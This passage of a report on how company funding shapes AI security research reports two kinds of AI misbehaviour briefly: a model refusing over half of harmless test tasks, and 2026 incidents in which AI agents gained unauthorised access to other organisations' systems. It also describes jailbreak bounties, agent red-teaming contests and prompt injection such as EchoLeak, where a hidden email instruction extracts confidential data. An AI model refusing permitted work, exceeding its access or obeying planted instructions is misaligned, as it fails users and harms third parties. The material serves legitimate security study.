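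The sponsors get these attacks cheaply: prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack in the first Gray Swan contest and less than $5 in the second, excluding the cost of running the contests. Firms also helped design the second contest's situations, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, although their employers' models were being tested. Gray Swan hid the models' names from entrants, which made it hard to target a rival's model. Hiding the names didn't limit the firms' influence over the situations, all of which gave the agent a single turn and so excluded attacks that develop over a long conversation.

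*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds of the arena between early 2026 and August. Reflection and other firms are also sponsoring a three-week contest on hidden instructions, this time against agent software that people already use.

### DARPA's contest in using AI for defence

Firms contributed to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a public programme that, unlike GARD, used AI to defend other software. Over two years, teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help.

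In the August 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software totalling 54 million lines of code. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems therefore repaired 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found, although DARPA gives 68% as the share of identified flaws repaired. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws.

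The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. These results are encouraging, but they combine the work of seven teams, so a user running only one system would probably find fewer flaws.

The winner, Team Atlanta, combined Georgia Tech and two South Korean universities with Samsung's research division. It received $4 million, and the next two teams received $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their language models ($50,000 per team). Microsoft gave computing credits for the semi-final, and both Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's security group offered expert advice.

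DARPA chose the problem and required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which four did on the day of the result. The firms contributed $1.05 million in credits for the final, far less than the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams. The credits did not give the firms ownership of the results, but the firms did get a public demonstration of what their models could do. A public agency can therefore accept help from firms on more open terms than Amazon set for its own contest, but it has to supply most of the money.

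### Permission to test closed models

Researchers who want to attack a closed model outside a contest have to use it under the firm's terms. Firms commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, reverse-engineering it or using its output to build a competing model. Studying jailbreaks means bypassing those safeguards, and the firm can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, since both send the same kind of prompt. It may therefore suspend the researcher's account in the middle of a study.

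Some firms have programmes for researchers. OpenAI's has offered approved applicants up to $1,000 in credits, enough for a small study. But the firm chooses who gets them, so a researcher who criticises it may worry about being turned down next time.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues at other universities and non-profit organisations proposed a safe harbour, a promise of protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith. It had two parts:

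- **Legal protection:** a firm would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting weaknesses and took care not to cause harm.
- **Protection of access:** a firm would not suspend their accounts for such work. Independent reviewers, for instance at universities, could approve researchers in advance, or the firm could offer a fair way to appeal.

Many firms already promise legal protection to people who look for ordinary software flaws. The promise to preserve researchers' account access is more specific to AI. Researchers can often examine ordinary software on their own computers, but a closed model runs only on the firm's machines, so legal protection alone would be of little use to someone who had lost their account. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter supporting both promises.

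Firms have responded mainly by paying for particular kinds of attack. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on many dangerous requests. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its safeguards on biology. Both firms chose who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. These schemes help a firm fix its product, but they are a poor substitute for a safe harbour, because the firm chooses what to test and university researchers gain little from findings they can't publish.

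Firms argue that open access would help attackers as well as researchers. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a published jailbreak may work on other firms' models. Longpre and his colleagues replied that firms' access programmes admit too few kinds of researcher, are underfunded and are not independent of the firms' interests. They also warned that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages people from looking for or reporting weaknesses.

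The firms' case is strongest for models that can help someone break into computers or make a weapon, and weaker for many tests of prompt injection. A researcher can test whether an email assistant obeys a hidden instruction by using a made-up inbox, where the worst result is a fictional message sent to the wrong address. Safeguards can impede even this work. Peters-Gill and his colleagues found in their study of CaMeL that Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of a set of harmless test tasks.

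### Glasswing and Daybreak

Firms most tightly restrict access to models that are good at finding software flaws. In May IBM (2026) announced that it had joined Project Glasswing, which Anthropic and other technology companies set up to protect widely used software. IBM looks for flaws in its own products and in open-source programs, repairs them and shares what it learns with the other members. IBM says it has used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for this and other defensive work.

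A month later IBM (2026) joined OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program and began selling a service that uses OpenAI's models to search customers' code for flaws. The service can read a customer's code but not change it. IBM will also use OpenAI's models in Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with its subsidiary Red Hat to repair open-source software.

One reason to give defenders such models first is how quickly attackers could use them. Mark Hughes, who runs IBM's cybersecurity consulting, told IBM's magazine that attackers used to take an average of 23 days to exploit a published flaw, and that some of the latest models had cut this to nine hours. IBM sells protection against such attacks, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are even roughly right, a firm that gave everyone access at once could expose software to attack before its owners had time to fix it.

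Both projects use AI to defend other software, but researchers also need access to the models to independently check the security of the AI itself, including how easily an attacker could misuse it and how well its safeguards work.

University groups do not seem to have comparable access. IBM describes Glasswing's members as AI companies, software makers and security firms. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said Daybreak was for "enterprises, governments, and other organizations", which could include universities, but IBM's announcements name none. Some university groups may have private agreements. The best documented help for university teams is the credit that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave in DARPA's contest, which ended with the contest.

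This difference could affect IBM and MIT's joint laboratory, where a project's IBM leader might be allowed to use a restricted model when the MIT professor is not. Unless Anthropic or OpenAI extended that permission to MIT, the professor would have to leave experiments on the model to IBM and could not repeat them.

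## Does company money change which problems are studied?

Company money probably affects which problems researchers study, mainly because firms can choose to support people who already work on subjects the firms care about. Most of the evidence comes from AI research in general and from research on social media. No study seems to show whether company grants caused AI security researchers to change topic. The field's long concentration on small changes to images has simpler explanations.

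### Four claims about influence

People who say that firms influence research may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Firms fund work they already like | What applicants studied before they applied, and which applicants the firm turned down |
| Funding moves researchers to new topics | Researchers' topics before and after a grant, compared with those of similar researchers who got none |
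| Funding changes what researchers conclude | Results from funded and independent teams that tested the same thing |
| Funding delays or prevents publication | Drafts, requests for changes and dates, including for papers that never appeared |

Company money can change how many people study a problem even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose ten professors work on AI security, four on prompt injection and six on poisoning, and a firm funds only the four. A comparison of funded and unfunded professors could suggest that the money changed what they study, when the firm only chose professors who already worked on prompt injection. But if each grant pays for two students to work on the same topic, the number of people working on prompt injection rises from 4 to 12, and their share of the field from 40% to 67%.

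This process is called industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cardiology. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe and effective. The money helped those scientists become prominent, and none of them had to be dishonest.

### How much researchers depend on firms

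Firms now lead basic AI research that universities used to do, and influence its direction, according to a 2023 paper in the journal Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT Sloan summarised. The three researchers compared firms and universities on several measures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorates from North American universities who joined firms | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
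| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Share of the largest AI models that came from firms | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that firms, alone or with universities, led 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, firms' image classifiers had on average 29 times as many parameters as universities' did, so a professor who wants to study the largest models often needs a firm's help. The figures cover AI as a whole. They show that firms can influence research, but they don't show which topics firms have changed.

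*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) searched for the funding records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and counted grants and awards from 14 technology companies, including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Of the 149 professors whose funding it could establish, 77 (52%) had received money from at least one of these companies. The other 118 had published too little information to tell, so the true share for all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

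Abdalla and Abdalla focused mainly on AI ethics research, where 19 of 33 professors with known funding (58%) had received company money. The share was also 58% among professors who worked on AI of any kind (48 of 83), so firms don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers. They did not look at security separately.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology firms with the American tobacco industry, which set up a council in the 1950s to pay for independent research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who controlled it rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive. Documents from later lawsuits revealed the industry's motives. No lawsuit has produced similar documents from technology firms. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that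 money can bias research without anyone intending it, and they do not claim that these firms set out to distort research.

The comparison with tobacco companies only partly fits AI security. Tobacco companies had little to gain from more proof that cigarettes were harmful. An AI firm loses customers if attackers break its product, so it has good reason to pay people to find flaws, but less reason to want those flaws made public.

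### Do company-funded papers cover different topics?

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

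The team also found that company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. Ten fields accounted for 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in the rest. This is weak evidence of influence because the differences are small and the team chose the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most, which makes those papers look more concentrated than the others.

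A clearer difference appears in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It checked whether any author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or written papers with their staff. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all 295 disclosed any. The ties were more common than usual in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms work.

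This pattern would appear if a firm preferred to blame its users for misinformation. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the ties changed scientists' priorities or the firms chose scientists who already shared the firms' priorities. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or joint work with each firm.

The same study shows that acknowledgements are unreliable. The team compared public records with journal editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company money. Some of the papers that Gnewuch and colleagues count as free of company money probably had it, which would make the real differences between the groups harder to see.

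Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI firms with six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The firms concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the firms' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as misinformation, medical use and finance. The universities' share was also low, at 6%, so commercial motives are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

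Commercial motives may help security research. Strauss and colleagues noticed that Google DeepMind published a lot on privacy and security, and suggested that Google needs such research to sell secure cloud services. However, they sorted papers by the authors' employers, so papers they counted as university work may also have had company funding.

### Does money change the conclusions?

The best evidence that company money can change which problems are studied comes from medicine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report in a 2025 essay that studies funded by drug and medical device makers routinely find the products more effective than other studies do.

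The choice of method can decide a result in research on technology. Academics working with Meta studied people who stopped using its platform before the 2020 US election and measured a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. If leaving had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and adjusting for this raised the figure to 7.6%, so they did not treat the effect as real. In an earlier study of whether its platform improved well-being, Meta had used a limit of 10%.

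The adjustment is good practice, so this case does not prove that Meta's involvement changed the conclusion. But it shows that a firm could get the answers it wanted by applying a stricter rule to harms than to benefits.

In AI security, the choice of attack matters most. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, for example, looked far safer against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker model trained to defeat it. A sponsor that wanted a favourable result could stop after the first test. Berkeley researchers published the worse figure, even though Meta had supported the original defence, but one case cannot show how often researchers do this. A proper comparison would have company-funded and independent teams attack the same defences with the same number of attempts, then check whether the funded teams reported fewer successful attacks.

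### Can a firm stop a paper?

Firms have the most control over their own staff. Researchers at technology companies generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish, according to the 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations teams before writing about certain topics.

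The best-known dispute involved Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said at the time that she had resigned. In another case, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the children's privacy.

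Firms may also publish less for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a press report that the company might be deliberately holding back research. They add that DeepMind had also taken on Google's Gemini products, which would leave less time for papers. Output could therefore fall without anyone blocking an unwelcome result.

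None of these cases involves a university team's paper on AI security. Some contracts do give firms the power to intervene. Amazon, for example, has the right to approve papers from its university contest. But a contract does not show how often the firm uses that power.

Publication delays are also harder to interpret in security than in other subjects. If a team discovers that a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward its owner's inbox, publishing at once could help criminals, so researchers commonly give the firm time to fix the flaw first. A delay would be more suspicious if the finding were embarrassing but harmless to publish, such as a poor score on a public benchmark. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the firm's requests and the dates it fixed each flaw.

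### What AI security's own records show

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, tracks research on attacks against machine learning, and its figures imply about 33,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024. Microsoft's researchers co-wrote 140 of them, Tencent's 128, Alibaba's 125 and IBM's 120. The ten most productive companies together account for at most 2.5% of the total, so company staff cannot have chosen the topics of most papers directly. The companies' influence may be greater than their share of articles, because other researchers cite their work more often. Microsoft's articles averaged 83.5 citations, compared with 43.3 for all articles with an American author.

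The ten most productive institutions are all in China or Singapore, so the four North American universities that Abdalla and Abdalla studied are a poor guide to who pays for research across the field.

The Observatory counts authors and not funders. Acknowledgements name the funders, but they often show a mixture:

- *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023), on training a shared model without a central server, lists Amazon, Apple, Intel and Meta alongside Canadian public funders and DARPA's GARD programme.
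- *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) lists Canadian public grants, a Google research award and computing power from Facebook. One of its researchers also worked part-time as head of a Samsung AI laboratory.
- *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) lists only the US Army and the US National Science Foundation.
- Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 published defences, acknowledge Google's support for one of the four researchers. The others had money from American, Swiss and German public agencies, including DARPA, and from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

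These four papers are not a representative sample, but they show why it is hard to trace a topic to a sponsor. When Amazon, Meta and DARPA all support the same work, readers cannot tell from the acknowledgements which of them, if any, affected the choice of problem.

A funding call offers a better test because it has a date and a list of wanted subjects. In its call for GARD, DARPA asked for work on some subjects and excluded others, such as privacy. Nobody appears to have published a count of the funded teams' papers on each subject before and after the money arrived. Such a count would measure the effect of public money, and studies of company grants could use it for comparison.

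### How to find out whether funding changes topics

The joint MIT and IBM laboratory has records that could support a causal study, because it has ranked proposals and turned most of them down. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were probably similar, so later differences between them would be more likely to come from the money. An investigator could classify each applicant's papers for three years before and after the decision, without knowing who had won, and calculate:

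effect = (funded after − funded before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

Suppose the share of papers on prompt injection rises from 20% to 50% among funded researchers, and from 20% to 35% among rejected applicants because the whole field is shifting toward the topic. The effect of the grant is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 15, or 15 percentage points.

One laboratory might not have enough researchers for a study. If the change in an individual's share typically varies by about 30 points (one standard deviation), a study with 20 researchers in each group would have a margin of error of about 19 points, too large to reliably detect an effect of 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 63 researchers in each group, so several firms would probably have to pool their records.

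The study would also need a comparison group of researchers with public grants of similar size. Anyone who wins money for a project on prompt injection is likely to write about prompt injection, whoever pays, so the comparison would help show whether company grants move researchers towards different topics from those public grants would have supported.

The laboratory's chairs make the final decision and may depart from the ranking, which would weaken the comparison. A lottery among proposals that reviewers rated equally would solve that problem. Irene Ko had probably chosen her subject before the laboratory paid for it, and the results would also show whether that is typical.

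### Why so much work on small changes to images?

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of CSET's workshop with Stanford, says that AI security makes up less than 1% of academic AI research by some counts. It adds that existing work focuses heavily on a few types of attack, such as adversarial examples, that may not be realistic.

Company money does not appear to be the main reason researchers have focused on small changes to images. If it were, publicly funded researchers should have studied a wider range of problems, and there is little sign that they did. RobustBench, which ranks defences against these changes, received mostly public funding. Firms also had reason to want other research, since real attackers, such as those who fooled the commercial phishing detector, used cruder methods. In 2018, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, was among the researchers who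 criticised the focus on small changes, although a firm might prefer an artificial problem because it draws attention away from flaws in its products.

Ease of measurement explains which problems are studied better than company money does. A program can score an attack on an image classifier without anyone judging the result. Researchers in other parts of AI also favor automatic scoring. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 94% of those on AI safety relied on automated measurements. It put the robustness of narrow models, which would include many image classifiers, in a separate category, and it did not record who funded the papers. The 94% figure shows that researchers like automatic scores, but not that this preference determined what they studied.

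Low cost must also have helped, because a student can run experiments on small pictures with modest equipment. But DeepMind could afford much larger experiments, and it still led the ranking for small pictures in 2020 and 2021. It more likely chose them because it could compare its results with everyone else's.

Such papers may also be easier to publish. A higher score on a known benchmark gives reviewers a simple reason to accept a paper, whereas a team that studies a new kind of attack must first persuade them that the attack matters. Someone could test this with submissions to ICLR, which makes rejected papers public. If papers on small changes were accepted more often than equally good papers on poisoning or extraction, students would have a reason to choose them even if no firm funded research.

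These explanations fit the history better than company funding does, though company support, including IBM's work on its toolbox, can add to their effects.

### What firms add, and what they have no reason to fund

Firms can improve research as well as influence it. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which joint papers by firms and universities were more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge. One reason may be that firms picked the best university teams, but firms also have resources those teams lack, such as records of real attacks and enough computing power to test large models.

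Company support does not always prevent criticism. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether testing models by attacking them, as many AI firms do, is a "silver bullet or security theater". Its acknowledgements list Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the supporters of its authors' research. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on Gray Swan's second contest, which exposed weaknesses in their employers' models. These examples show that firms sometimes allow unwelcome findings to appear, but not how many findings they held back.

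A firm has good reason to fund the discovery of a flaw that it can fix before its customers notice. It has much less reason to fund the following:

- **Comparisons it may lose:** a study of which company's email assistant leaks the most data would help buyers, but could cost the sponsor sales.
- **Flaws it cannot repair:** once a firm has released a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.
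- **Harm to people who are not customers:** when an assistant leaks an inbox, the people who wrote the messages also lose their privacy, although they never chose the product.
- **Evidence for stricter rules:** research might show that agents are not yet safe enough to control bank accounts, which would hurt every firm that sells them.

Some useful work goes unfunded because its benefits are spread too widely. Suppose a shared test costs $1 million and would save each of ten firms $300,000. Together they would save $3 million, but no firm would pay for it alone. A consortium can solve this problem by splitting the cost. It is unlikely to fund research that could provide evidence for stricter rules, because all its members have the same reason to refuse.

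The CSET workshop's report concludes that firms may spend too little on security and that public money could fill the gap. But public funders also have their own priorities. DARPA excluded privacy from its GARD program, so a team that wanted to stop models from revealing patients' records had to look elsewhere for money. IBM covered privacy in its toolbox anyway, probably because of business demand.

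## Do the problems studied match those that practitioners face?

The problems studied only partly match those that practitioners face. In surveys since 2020, people who build AI systems at work have worried more about ordinary break-ins, data leaks and poisoning than about evasion, the attack that researchers have studied most. Real attackers also seem to prefer simple tricks to the carefully calculated image changes described in research papers. The match has improved with prompt injection, because researchers now study an attack that works on products people use. But nobody has a reliable count of attacks on AI systems, so it is hard to say how closely research matches the current threat.

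### What practitioners worry about

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews that Microsoft employees conducted at 28 organisations. At each organisation they spoke to a developer of machine learning models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity.

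All 28 organizations considered AI security important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", meaning targeted fraudulent emails and malicious programs. Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted attacks because large firms such as Google and Facebook had published them.

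The interviewers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose extraction and two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose physical attacks such as stickers on a road sign, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. Most of the attacks that toolkits offer, however, are evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, so the answers may reflect news coverage as well as risk.

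The sample left out start-ups and included few organisations outside the United States and Europe. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports in one place that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools and in another that 22 of 25 did, and the answers about the worst attack add up to 29. These errors are too small to change the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

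Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, used an anonymous questionnaire to reach 139 practitioners. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Their descriptions were less clear:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attacks on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
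| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on machine learning are uncertain. Two were errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another, people spammed a system to improve their chances in a job search. The most detailed reply described workers who stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. This is poisoning, but it required no technical skill.

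Five replies out of 139 is 3.6%. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be from about 1.5% to 8%. This sample was not random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online groups. One group was for users of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the respondents may have known more about such attacks than most practitioners. But some may have missed attacks or not reported them. The questionnaire included an impossible attack as a check. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

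### Where research papers assume too much

In the 2022 survey, respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data. To test assumptions of this kind, the same researchers asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and change in their systems, then compared the answers with what research papers assume (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

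About 72% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, but at least 42% of that group took some of their data from public sources. An attacker could still tamper with that data by altering a public website and waiting for the firm to collect the page. Most of the poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data, but few respondents took that proportion from public sources. Most took either none or much more.

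Access to the finished model was also limited. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders what a white-box evasion attack needs, which is the model itself and a way to submit inputs. RobustBench, with its fixed budget and full access to the model, tests a situation that few of them faced. Black-box evasion was possible against 34.6% of the systems, but many of these limited the number of queries:

| Queries outsiders may send | Share of practitioners | Evasion papers needing this many | Extraction papers needing this many |
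|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of these systems (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6). Reducing the number of queries to a few dozen could raise that share to as much as 44%. Reducing it from 100,000 to 10,000 would help much less, although it might look like a larger improvement in a paper.

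Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, but that papers often assume attackers have more advantages than they do in practice. Their margin of error of about six percentage points assumes a random sample, but they recruited participants through social media, LinkedIn and online groups. They also turned away people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

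### A small study from Carnegie Mellon

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited the professionals through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a Carnegie Mellon alumni site, so some answers may be about three years older than the paper.

Five of the professionals had found security weaknesses in machine learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning when asked which attack most likely described the danger. The paper also reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The evidence does not support this, because the question used to measure concern asked whether machine learning was "essential in today's computer ecosystem", and someone could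 strongly agree with that without worrying about attacks.

Fifteen Carnegie Mellon students tried two capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players exploit a system to reveal a hidden code. Twelve solved the first, which involved training a product classifier by typing sentences. Nobody solved the second, in which they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it mistook one cookie for another product. Afterwards the students were more positive about using such puzzles to learn about machine learning. But the researchers had recruited people who already liked security or these contests, and did not test what the students learned. The study is a reasonable trial of a teaching method, but its 12 professionals are too few to represent the industry.

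Across these surveys, practitioners put ordinary security first and often fear poisoning more than evasion. The 2022 survey took its list of attacks from the Microsoft interviews, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The surveys are good evidence that practitioners' priorities differ from researchers', though they reveal little about how often attacks happen.

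### Real attackers and the attackers in papers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers often study a machine learning model on its own, whereas an attacker has to get past a whole system. It supports this with three cases from industry. Its six authors came from the University of Liechtenstein, King's College London, Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence.

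At Facebook, a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers of defence. The first three check whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. The last examines the picture itself, which is the step most papers attack. A spammer who sent thousands of test pictures to learn how the classifier worked would probably be stopped at the first layer. Spammers who are blocked usually cannot tell which layer stopped them.

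The next case is the commercial phishing detector described earlier. It uses several image classifiers to look for company logos and login forms, and gives each page a score for how likely it is to be phishing. Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page and blurs the logo. A customer still recognises the bank, but the software can't read its name, so it has no genuine page to compare with the copy. A typical paper would have given the attacker a very different task:

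| | The phishing attacker | The attacker in a typical paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A system with several parts | One neural network |
| Information | Little or nothing about how the system works | The model's gradients, or answers to many queries |
| Method | Blur, crop or remove a logo, or misspell a word | Calculate a tiny change to every pixel |
| What must stay the same | The page must still fool a customer | The picture must look almost identical |

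Among the 100 suspicious pages that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. The researchers admit they cannot prove how the criminals made the pages. They could also have missed the most skilful attacks, because they looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, and a well-made adversarial example might have caused it to accept the page with high confidence.

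The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two experts, used only 320 queries and made their final submission on day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Papers often use the number of queries to measure the effort behind an attack, which would rank the winners' attack as easier even though it involved more people and finished later. The comparison is rough, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

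Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021:

| Feature | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Studied evasion | 52% |
| Released their code | 51% |
| Did not mention cost | 27% |
| Experimented on a real machine learning system | 20% |
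| Used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |

The review does not say that any of the papers it covers are wrong. One team can reasonably test a single image classifier, but if most teams do so, few people study the systems that firms use. The review left out machine learning conferences, where researchers have published many of the best-known attacks and defences.

### Counting the cost of an attack

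Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that a threat model cover every part of a system and include the costs to both attacker and defender. A defender should estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, then compare the expected loss with the price of a defence. Suppose a bank expects 500 blurred-logo pages and one page made with gradients to get past its detector each year, at a cost of $400 each. A $50,000 defence that stopped every blurred-logo page would prevent $200,000 in losses, while spending the same amount to stop the gradient attack would prevent only $400.

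Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, made a similar point in an online discussion that the paper quotes. He said the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark that defenders can recognise, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Because so many simpler attacks already get through, he saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples.

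The paper also recommends closer cooperation between firms and universities, and more willingness to publish code. It suggests that some researchers keep their code private because they fear criticism, and that the field should treat mistakes as something to learn from.

### Should researchers prepare for rare attacks?

Other researchers reply that security work should consider the worst case. Attackers adapt, and a defence that nobody has tried hard to break may fail once someone has a reason to try. Defences can also take years to develop. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on defending against small image changes that mislead models, and even the best defences still fail often. If they had waited until criminals used such attacks, firms would have had even less protection.

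Prompt injection is a good test of this argument. Developers were discussing defences by 2023, before many people had assistants that could send email or run code. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 and 2026 the public catalogue of software flaws listed several in AI agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot. Another flaw, EchoLeak, let a hidden instruction in an email extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

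Researchers were right to study prompt injection before it was common. If they had studied only the attacks that practitioners already feared, they would have started later. Surveying practitioners would not have led them to it. In 2020, Microsoft interviewers offered a list of 11 attacks, and prompt injection was not among them.

The same example also supports Apruzzese and colleagues, who expected criminals to prefer attacks that take little effort. An attacker can carry out prompt injection by writing a hidden instruction in ordinary English, with no gradients and little expertise. Most of the earlier work on tiny image changes did not provide a defence against it. Researchers still use two practices from that work, stating a threat model and testing defences with adaptive attacks, along with some of its methods of calculating attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues call these two practices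 foundational to testing AI systems today.

The worst-case argument therefore justifies studying some rare attacks, but not spending most of the effort on one of them. A rare attack that would become easy if a new product succeeded deserves more attention than one that would remain difficult.

### Which attacks happen now?

Published incident counts are rising, but most don't specifically measure attacks on AI systems. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These figures include deliberate attacks as well as every other kind of harm, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. The paper also cites an 89% yearly rise in attacks by criminals who use AI, but most of those attacks don't target AI systems.

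In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents do not fill the gap either, because the AI was not the target.

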